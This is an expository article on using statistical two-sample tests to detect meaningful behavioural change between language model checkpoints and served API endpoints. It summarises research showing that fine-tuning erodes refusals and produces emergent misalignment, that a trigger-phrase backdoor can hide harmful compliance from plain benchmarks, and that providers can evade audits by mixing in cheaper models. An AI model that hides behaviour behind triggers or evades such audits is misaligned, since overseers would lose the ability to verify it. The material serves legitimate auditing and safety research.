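# Detecting behaviourally meaningful change between model checkpoints with two-sample tests

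## What a two-sample test can say about two checkpoints

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. Developers usually train a checkpoint further to add a skill or suit a customer, and each round produces a new checkpoint that may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether to reject the claim that two sets of data came from the same distribution. Applied to a new checkpoint and the older one used as the standard of comparison (the reference model), such a test can show that something has changed, but not by itself that the change matters for safety.

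### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its commonest form each training example pairs a prompt with a target reply, and training shifts the weights so that the target replies become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

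Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions that precede a conversation, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target reply. The sum runs over the training examples only. It has no term for the model's answers to any other prompt, so whatever happens to those answers is a side effect.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, the main alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly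 at the reference model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and save a checkpoint that runs at the same speed as any other.

LoRA usually changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which measured models trained by reinforcement learning (on rewards instead of target replies), found that the total weight change under LoRA was about a seventh of that under full fine-tuning. It also found that LoRA left the first and last layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities, unchanged, bit for bit. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that token probabilities also shift less under LoRA. A LoRA fine-tune should therefore be harder to detect than a full one.

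Fine-tuning can seriously weaken a model's safety as a side effect. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and counted the share with the worst grade. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. More surprisingly, harmless data also raised it. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a later model. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%.

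Besides losing refusals, a model can develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task brings out bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it advocated, among other things, eradicating humanity. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen such datasets under one procedure. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained matched controls on the same prompts with harmless replies. The controls barely changed, but the models trained on the bad replies varied widely. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Ministral-3-14B moved 57% of the way from its starting rate of misaligned replies to the worst possible rate, while Qwen3.8-27B moved 0.1%. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once,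 so some of the spread may be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the training data doesn't look bad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that human users had posted to StackOverflow. The most up-voted answers induced some broad misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones. A developer who inspects only the dataset may therefore miss the problem, which is a reason to compare the checkpoints themselves.

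Repeating a full safety evaluation after every round of training is expensive. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe two situations that need a quicker test. In the internal audit, a company keeps fine-tuning a model that has already passed its evaluations and wants early warning of drastic changes in areas the training was not supposed to affect. In the external audit, a regulator has certified a model and wants to check that the company is still serving it, using the API (the interface customers use to send prompts and receive replies).

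### The vocabulary of the test

A model draws its replies at random, so two batches from the same checkpoint will differ. A difference between two checkpoints' average scores is therefore not enough to show that the model has changed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, states that on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise, and that a single model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

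Let P be the distribution of some measurement under the reference model and Q its distribution under the new checkpoint. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is P = Q, and a different choice of prompts gives a different hypothesis. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) makes the prompts an explicit part of the hypothesis by drawing them for both models from one fixed distribution and comparing the joint distributions of prompt and reply.

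A test can err by rejecting a null hypothesis that is true (a false alarm, or Type I error) or by failing to reject one that is false (a Type II error). The significance level is the maximum false alarm rate, which the tester sets in advance, often at 5% by convention. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given real difference exists. A test with 80% power against a large change may have almost none against a small one, so a power figure is incomplete without the difference it refers to.

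The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the significance level. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the two checkpoints are the same. It also cannot be used to judge the size of the difference unless the sample size is known.

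*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) defines a test as consistent if its power approaches 1 for every departure from the null hypothesis as the samples grow. This property is desirable in general but awkward for comparing checkpoints, because fine-tuning almost always changes the output distribution by some amount, and a consistent test of exact equality will detect even a tiny change given enough samples.

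### A permutation test on eight scores

To illustrate the permutation test with invented numbers, suppose a judge model rates replies for harmfulness from 1 to 10. Four replies from the reference model score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four from the new checkpoint score 4, 6, 7 and 8.

1. Choose a statistic that grows with the difference between the samples. Here it is the mean of the new checkpoint's scores minus the mean of the reference model's: 6.25 − 2.75 = 3.5.
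2. Pool the eight scores and discard the labels that record which model each came from.
3. Divide the pool into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways. Compute the statistic for each.
4. Count the divisions whose statistic lies at least as far from zero as 3.5, in either direction.
5. Divide the count by 70. The result is the p-value.

Only four divisions qualify:

| Scores assigned to the new checkpoint | Scores assigned to the reference model | Difference in means |
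|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | +4.0 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 (as observed) | 1, 2, 3, 5 | +3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | −3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | −4.0 |

The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, so the test does not reject at the 5% level. If the tester had declared beforehand that only a rise in harmfulness would count, two divisions would qualify, the p-value would be 0.029, and the test would reject. The tester has to declare the direction before looking at the data, because picking the favourable direction afterwards doubles the false alarm rate.

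The shuffle works because, if both models' scores come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary and all 70 divisions are equally likely. A division among the most extreme 5% therefore turns up at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution's shape. But the test can lack the power to detect a real change. With three replies per model there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1 and the test can never reject at the 5% level, however much the new checkpoint has changed.

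With 100 replies per model, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to divide the pooled replies into two equal groups, so in practice software tries a random selection of them. Gao and colleagues also calculate the p-value by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference model and computing the statistic, to see how it varies when nothing has changed. This requires more samples from the reference model than the permutation procedure, which may have less power. With either method, the statistic can be a difference in means, a distance between two collections of text (such as the maximum mean discrepancy), or the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two models apart.

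### Three claims that a rejection might support

Someone who reads that a test rejected may take away any of three conclusions:

- The weights of the two checkpoints differ.
- The output distributions differ on the prompts that the tester chose.
- A named behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, has changed by more than a stated tolerance (the size of difference one is willing to let pass), and has changed for the worse.

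Anyone who holds both weight files can compare them directly and hardly needs a statistical test to tell whether they differ. For an outsider, a rejection is decent evidence that the weights differ, but not proof. Gao and colleagues note that an API provider, in cutting costs or adding functions, may store the weights at lower numerical precision, add a watermark to the text, or implement the sampling settings wrongly. Each of these can shift the outputs without any training.

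Subject to the test's false alarm rate, a rejection supports the claim that the two checkpoints' outputs differ on the chosen prompts. It leaves open how they behave on other prompts. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose instructions ended in three "magic words", mixed with 100 examples of refusing harmful instructions. On the plain benchmark, 4.2% of the fine-tuned model's replies received the worst grade, compared with 1.8% for the original model, so a tester who didn't know the magic words would see little difference. With the words appended, the share was 63.3%. Damage can be uneven even without a deliberate trigger. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score ranged from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others.

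A safety team needs to know whether a model behaves worse, and a change in its weights does not establish that. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. With full fine-tuning, unsafe answers rose to 75.4%, as described above, but with LoRA they fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. The weights changed in both runs, so a two-sided test with enough data would reject in both, even though the LoRA model had become slightly safer. With 5,000 examples, however, the LoRA model's unsafe answers reached 44.8%.

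In a second case, Qwen3.8-27B, the training data in that experiment was meant to do harm, but the rate of misaligned replies only went from 0.135 to 0.137. Domingues and colleagues checked that the LoRA additions had trained properly and were active during evaluation. They suspect the architecture is responsible, because in 48 of the model's 64 layers LoRA did not modify the components that pass information between tokens. A comparison of weights would have flagged this model as readily as the ones that became badly misaligned.

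Acharyya and colleagues call a rejection statistically significant but not operationally significant when the difference is real but the user has no reason to care about it. Their example concerns two spellings of one question put to one model, but the distinction applies equally to two checkpoints.

### How many replies it takes

The simplest behaviour score is a yes or no: the reply is harmful or it is not. Let the true rates be p₁ for the reference model and p₂ for the new checkpoint, and take n independent replies from each. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error, its typical random fluctuation, of

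√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

To reject at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting |p₁ − p₂| equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula in the sample-size calculator of the consultancy Select Statistics:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

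For a rise in harmful replies from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, the squared difference is 0.0025, and n comes to about 430. (A medical article, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, works through the same two rates for repeat surgery with a slightly different formula and arrives at 433 patients per group.) Other changes need very different amounts of data:

| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Replies needed per model |
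|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial habit, clear shift | 50% | 60% | about 380 |
| Harmful replies double | 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| Rare harmful replies double | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| Trivial habit, slight shift | 50% | 51% | about 39,000 |
| Misaligned replies, Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 13.7% | about 460,000 |

If a model's rate of opening replies with "Sure", a trivial habit, moved from 50% to 51%, a test with 430 replies per model would detect the change only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises false alarms. With 39,000 replies per model, it would detect that change four times in five, and would almost always detect a doubling of harmful replies from 5%. Both results would then count as "significant", so that label would not distinguish the trivial change from the harmful one. The order of the table shows a worse problem. A clear shift in a trivial habit is far easier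 to detect than a doubling of a rare harm, because the formula depends on the rates of the behaviours and not on how much they matter.

All these figures assume that replies are independent, which is often untrue of evaluation data. Ten replies to the same prompt, or to ten paraphrases of the same question, tend to agree with one another and so carry less information than ten unrelated replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, so clustering this strong would raise a requirement of 430 replies to about 4,000. The usual remedy is to treat the whole cluster as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance,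 resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any rejection must be a false alarm. Any comparison of checkpoints could include this test with little extra effort.

Using the same prompts for both models, by contrast, reduces the variance of the estimated difference. Some prompts draw harmful replies from almost any model and others from none, and subtracting the two models' scores prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. In Miller's example, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation between the models is 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third. He calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would then take about 969 questions, at the same 5% level and 80% power.

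Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. With 198 questions, Miller finds that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Beyond that, most of the remaining error comes from variation between questions, and only adding questions reduces it. This limit applies when the tester wants a conclusion about prompts in general, as most auditors do. Repeated sampling is enough for a conclusion about only those 198 prompts.

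Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the pre-trained model they descend from, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They paired the results by question and tested at the 1% level. The test found a difference in average harmlessness for 5 of 16 models on 24 questions, for all 7 models tested on 320 questions about harmful topics, and for only 3 of 5 models on 1,414 everyday questions. The sets of models differ, so the comparison is rough, but using more prompts evidently does not make up for using prompts on which little has changed.

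### What to measure, and who can measure it

A two-sample test compares checkpoints only through a representation of them, which may be text, token probabilities, behaviour scores or activations. The representation determines which differences the test can find, and testers often have to use whichever one they can access.

Text requires the least access, since anyone who can send prompts and read replies can collect two samples. Gao and colleagues designed their test for this situation. However, text retains every difference in wording, relevant or not. For example, after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, they could tell it from the original by how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia. This result supports the claim that the two models' outputs differ, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

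Behaviour scores need the same access plus a scorer, which may be a classifier, a judge model or a person. The scorer reduces each reply to one number, such as a toxicity or refusal score. This deliberately discards other information, so a change in wording that doesn't affect the score can't cause the test to reject. Of the four representations, this one comes closest to the claim about worse behaviour. However, somebody has to choose the behaviour beforehand, and the scorer's mistakes enter the data.

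Reading token probabilities requires the model's weights or an API that reports them. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token before picking one, and using these probabilities (usually as logarithms, called log probabilities) instead of a sampled token removes the randomness of sampling. For questions whose answer is a single token, Miller shows that this can cut the variance of an average score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer. The reduction is smaller or absent when the behaviour of interest develops over a long reply, because the probability of the first token may have little to do with what appears in the fourth paragraph.

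Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer and token position. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has and an outside auditor usually doesn't. Acharyya and colleagues point out that anyone with access to log probabilities or internals also has access to the replies, so the developer can run every kind of test, while the API customer can run only those on text and scores. Given the same prompt, a checkpoint computes the same activations each time, apart from rounding. Different vectors on one prompt are therefore enough to show that two checkpoints differ, and the statistical question is whether the difference follows a pattern across prompts. Zhang and colleagues found one such pattern when they subtracted activations before fine-tuning from those after it, with the shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation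 prompts pointing in similar directions. The vectors alone can't show whether a shift of that kind makes the replies more harmful.

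## Testing whether two sets of generated text come from the same model

A tester who can only send prompts and read replies has two sets of text to compare. Text has no average to subtract, so the tester first has to turn the replies into numbers. Gao and colleagues do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) made the MMD into a general-purpose test.

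### The maximum mean discrepancy

Take a function f that assigns a number to every possible reply, such as its length, and compare its average under the two models. If P = Q, the averages agree for every f. If P and Q differ, the averages disagree for at least one f. The MMD is the largest disagreement within a chosen family F of functions:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of ( E_P[f] − E_Q[f] )

where E_P and E_Q are averages under the reference model and the new checkpoint. The family has to be rich enough to expose a difference, but restricted enough that an estimate from limited data settles down.

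A kernel makes it unnecessary to search through the functions one by one. A kernel k is a formula that scores how similar two replies are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features (numbers that describe a reply), and k multiplies the two replies' features pairwise and adds up the products. Let F contain the weighted sums of those features, with a cap on the overall size of the weights. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared MMD is then the squared distance between the two models' average features, which works out to

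MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are independent replies from the reference model, and z and z′ are independent replies from the new checkpoint. The first two terms measure how much each model's replies resemble one another, and the last measures how much they resemble the other model's. If the models are the same, the terms cancel.

To estimate this from data, the tester replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of replies, leaving out comparisons of a reply with itself. Because the estimate is unbiased, it can be slightly negative when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues call the squared quantity MMD. They also set k to zero for replies to different prompts, so only replies to the same prompt can count as similar.

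### A calculation on six short replies

Gao and colleagues recommend the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose each word is one token and a tester sends one prompt three times to each model. The reference model replies "I cannot help", "I cannot assist" and "We cannot help". The new checkpoint replies "I can help", "I can assist" and "You can help".

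Within the reference model's replies, the three pairs match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The new checkpoint's replies happen to give the same numbers. Between the models there are nine pairs:

| | I cannot help | I cannot assist | We cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can help | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| I can assist | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| You can help | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These add up to 9, so the average is 1, and the estimate is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 1 = 4/3. In a permutation test, only the real division of the replies and the same division with the model labels swapped reach 4/3, so the p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with three replies per model.

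If "won't" replaces "can" in all three of the new checkpoint's replies, every count stays the same, and so does the MMD. A model that has stopped refusing therefore gets the same score as one that refuses in different words.

### How the kernel determines what the test means

The strictest kernel is the one-hot kernel, which is 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. Gretton and colleagues show that with this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum, over all possible replies, of the squared difference between their probabilities under the two models. This sum is zero only if P = Q. A test using any kernel with this property, including universal kernels, can detect any difference between P and Q given enough data.

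In the example above, however, no two replies are identical, so all three averages are zero under the one-hot kernel, and so is the estimate. Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ different replies of 50 tokens. Most of these are gibberish that the model would never write, but ten real replies to an open-ended prompt will still rarely include a duplicate. When Gao and colleagues tried the one-hot kernel on continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, its power was around 5%, no better than the false alarm rate they had allowed. It did better on programming problems, reaching 77% against one kind of change, presumably because short pieces of code repeat more often.

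The all-substrings kernel is also universal. It counts every run of tokens that two replies share, wherever the run occurs. "I cannot help" and "Sadly I cannot help" share six runs, whereas the Hamming kernel scores them 0 because the extra word shifts the others by one place. Because the all-substrings kernel measures partial overlap, it needs less data than the one-hot kernel, but it was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues had to run fewer simulations.

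The Hamming kernel isn't universal. Its features record only how often each token appears at each position, not which tokens appear together. Suppose a reference model answers "bleach dangerous" half the time and "water safe" the other half, and a new checkpoint answers "bleach safe" and "water dangerous" equally often. Each word is as frequent as before at its position, so the MMD is exactly zero and more samples wouldn't help the test detect the change. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for power in small samples, on the grounds that the changes people make to language models tend to shift token frequencies too.

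No choice of kernel fully solves the problem of small samples. Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. In a language-model version of their construction, a provider stores 62,500 past replies to a prompt and answers each new request by replaying one at random. A tester who draws 250 replies will see no repeats about 60% of the time, and in those cases has a genuine sample from the original model. No statistic could detect the replaying from those 250 replies, so the tester would need a larger sample.

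The kernel also determines what a rejection means. If the only feature is whether a reply passes an automatic check, such as running code against test cases, the MMD for a prompt is the squared difference between the two models' pass rates. A rejection then means that accuracy has changed, and two models that pass equally often get a score of zero however differently they write. Replacing the check with a classifier for harmful replies would similarly give a test for a change in harmfulness.

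*AgentProv* (2026) gives a practical example of a narrow feature. It audits providers of AI agents by recording which tool the model chooses in a set of standard situations and comparing the choices with a one-hot kernel. There are only a few tools, so identical choices are common and the one-hot kernel's usual weakness largely disappears. The test can detect any change in tool choice but is unaffected by changes in wording.

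### Power against quantization and watermarking

Gao and colleagues first tested models they knew had been changed. They compared the full 32-bit weights with versions quantized to 16, 8 and 4 bits, which saves memory by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. They also tested a watermark, which biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text.

Each test used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a 100-character string from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. Replies were limited to 50 tokens and sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Each test compared 250 replies from each model, an average of ten per prompt, at the 5% significance level. Power estimates came from repeating the test 100 times for each of ten sets of prompts, on five models.

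With ten replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of any test tried. This median is across the four kinds of change, so it hardly reflects the test's failure on one of them, the change from 32-bit to 16-bit. The test had much less power there, and its power grew only slowly as the sample increased to 100 replies per prompt. Other tests reached full power on the same change with enough data. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions evidently differ in ways that mostly don't show up in token frequencies at each position.

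Power also varied greatly between models. Gao and colleagues report these figures, which include three further models, for ten replies per prompt:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
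| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

When comparing a model with itself, the test rejected between 4% and 7% of the time, about as often as it should. The 6% rejection rate for 8-bit Gemma-2 falls within that range, so it does not show that the test detected a change.

The test's ability to detect a change also depends on the prompts. For Llama-3 8B, it detected 8-bit quantization 11% of the time with only English prompts, and every time with only French or only Spanish prompts. An auditor who used only English prompts might have concluded that the 8-bit version was faithful to the original.

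Most APIs return plain text rather than tokens, so the test has to compare replies character by character, which makes differences harder to detect. The test's power against 8-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, but using fifty replies per prompt raised it to 96%.

### Why a later study was more pessimistic

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. Its revised version concludes that statistical tests on text need many queries and fail to detect subtle substitutions.

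That conclusion seems at odds with the 77.4% because the median covers watermarking as well as quantization, and Gao and colleagues' average over models includes two with 70 billion parameters, whose 8-bit and 4-bit versions they detected every time. The original results also include very low power for some smaller models, as the table shows for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. They also support the need for many queries, since power rose from 38% with ten replies per prompt to 100% with fifty when Gao and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B with its 4-bit version character by character. The 77.4% is therefore a poor guide to whether the test will work on a particular small model.

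Gao and colleagues assume that a provider serves one altered model to everyone, whereas Cai and colleagues consider providers who try to avoid detection, for instance by sending only some queries to a cheaper model. This tactic is effective against an MMD test. If a share s of replies comes from the cheaper model, the difference in average features is multiplied by s and the squared MMD by s², so sending it half the queries reduces the squared MMD to a quarter of what it would be if every query went there.

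Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, measured the effect of such mixing by varying the share of altered replies from none to all and averaging the test's power over that range. A test that rejected 5% of the time whatever the share would score 0.05. With ten replies to each of ten prompts, compared character by character, the Hamming test scored 0.63 for a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2 3B but only 0.21 for 4-bit Gemma-2 9B. For 8-bit versions of three models, it scored between 0.04 and 0.16. These results support Cai and colleagues' pessimism about subtle substitutions, although the samples were less than half the size of the original ones and the replies stopped at 30 tokens.

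Zhu and colleagues propose a different test that also works on the API's text but needs the reference model's token probabilities. For each prompt, the tester takes one reply from the API and 100 from the reference model. Each reply is scored by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens among the possible next ones. The tester then finds the fraction of reference replies that score lower than the API's reply. If the models are the same, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so the test concludes that the models differ when the spread is uneven. It did better than the Hamming test at detecting 4-bit versions, scoring 0.39 for Gemma-2 9B, but no better at detecting 8-bit ones. The difficulty with 8-bit versions therefore cannot be due only to the Hamming kernel.

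### The audit of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used their test to check whether 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model served by a particular company) gave replies that matched those from the weights Meta had released. The endpoints covered four Llama models served by nine companies. Gao and colleagues accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both. They tested at the 1% significance level and repeated each test on ten samples. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

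The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: four each from Amazon and Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The MMD is a distance, so it also gave an estimate of how far each endpoint was from the original weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights by 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the same distance as a baseline for identifying which model another was fine-tuned from, ranking the candidates from nearest to farthest.

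The Hamming test can also reject honest deployments. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of graphics card, it rejected about 14% of the time for Llama and Mistral at a nominal 5% level. It rejected every time for Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, although two other tests showed little difference. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place, and the Hamming kernel compares characters place by place. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

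The audit also shows that detection is only loosely tied to the quality of the replies. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with accuracy on one of the prompt sets, HumanEval, a collection of programming problems with automatic checks. Across pairs of deployments, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, and it did not show which deployment was better. For example, the test rejected two versions of Llama-3.1 8B at similar rates on HumanEval, Fireworks' every time and Groq's 98% of the time. But Fireworks' version solved 68% of the problems and Groq's solved 26%, compared with 67% for Meta's 32-bit weights.

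### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and on code

In the experiment closest to comparing checkpoints, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct themselves. They trained two versions on 1,000 examples each. One dataset came from the same Wikipedia task as the test prompts but didn't overlap with them, and the other consisted of instructions and answers about computer code. They used full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is small and so changes the weights only slightly at each step. They saved checkpoints during training and compared each one with the original model using the Hamming test on the Wikipedia prompts.

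After one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps, the test detected both versions with more than 50% power. Power was higher, and rose sooner, for the model trained on Wikipedia text, as expected, since the training and the test covered the same task. The result for code is more informative because nothing in that dataset was meant to affect how the model continues an encyclopedia article in German or Russian. Training on it still changed those continuations enough for the test to detect the change more often than not from 250 replies. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of prompt.

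This result is useful to an auditor because it shows that the test can detect training on a task the auditor never thought to include in the prompts. But it also means that the auditor can infer very little from a rejection about what the training was. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful replies before and after training, so their result does not show whether the model became more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

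Zhu and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 500 examples from either Alpaca or BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to harmful questions. The Hamming test's power rose with training on both datasets. Because the datasets also differ in topic and style, a difference in power between them would be hard to attribute to harmfulness. The experiment does show that harmless training is enough to trigger the test. The test also readily detected hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores of 0.75 or more, although the weights had not changed.

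The usefulness of a rejection therefore depends on who runs the test. A company that has just fine-tuned its model already knows that the output distribution has changed. A regulator who has certified a model and expects it to stay the same learns something from a rejection, because an unexplained difference is a reason to investigate.

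## Detecting a small fine-tune from a single output token

A regulator who has certified a model doesn't know when the company might change it, so the regulator has to test it repeatedly. This is expensive if each test needs long replies to many prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by requesting a single token and recording its log probabilities instead of its text. Their method, logprob tracking, can detect a single step of fine-tuning. In a second study, an overlapping group did almost as well with APIs that return only text.

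### One letter in, one token out

The tester sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output. Along with the token, the API returns the log probabilities of the most probable candidates, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider. The tester does this N times for the reference model and N times for the model under test, and then:

1. Lists every token that appears in any of the 2N replies.
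2. Fills the gaps. If a token is missing from a reply, the tester gives it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Averages each token's log probability within each of the two samples.
4. Takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Runs a permutation test on S.

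Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −1.20, −2.10 and −3.00 before a change and −1.25, −2.00 and −3.15 after it. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10.

Log probabilities are much more informative than sampled tokens. Suppose a token's log probability rises by 0.1, taking its probability from 30% to about 33%. By the formula for yes-or-no scores, a tester who sees only which token the model picks would need about 3,400 replies from each model to detect that rise with 80% power. If the tester can see the log probability, and it fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the same calculation gives about four replies from each model.

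The drawback is that the method needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a single gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) returned them.

### Why an unchanged model gives different numbers

The log probabilities a model returns for "x" fluctuate from one request to the next, even when the model hasn't changed. A difference alone therefore doesn't prove a change, so detecting one requires statistics.

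The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, this format can only represent numbers in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers separately, each is less than half a step, so the total rounds back to 1 both times.

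The order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing, because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software may divide the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified variation in batch size, caused by varying server load, as the main reason that endpoints fluctuate. Successive requests may also go to different types of graphics card.

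These tiny errors can also change the generated text. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answers diverged at that token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied only the batch size. In bfloat16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth, the tokens differed in 25% of the pairs of runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, no pairs diverged.

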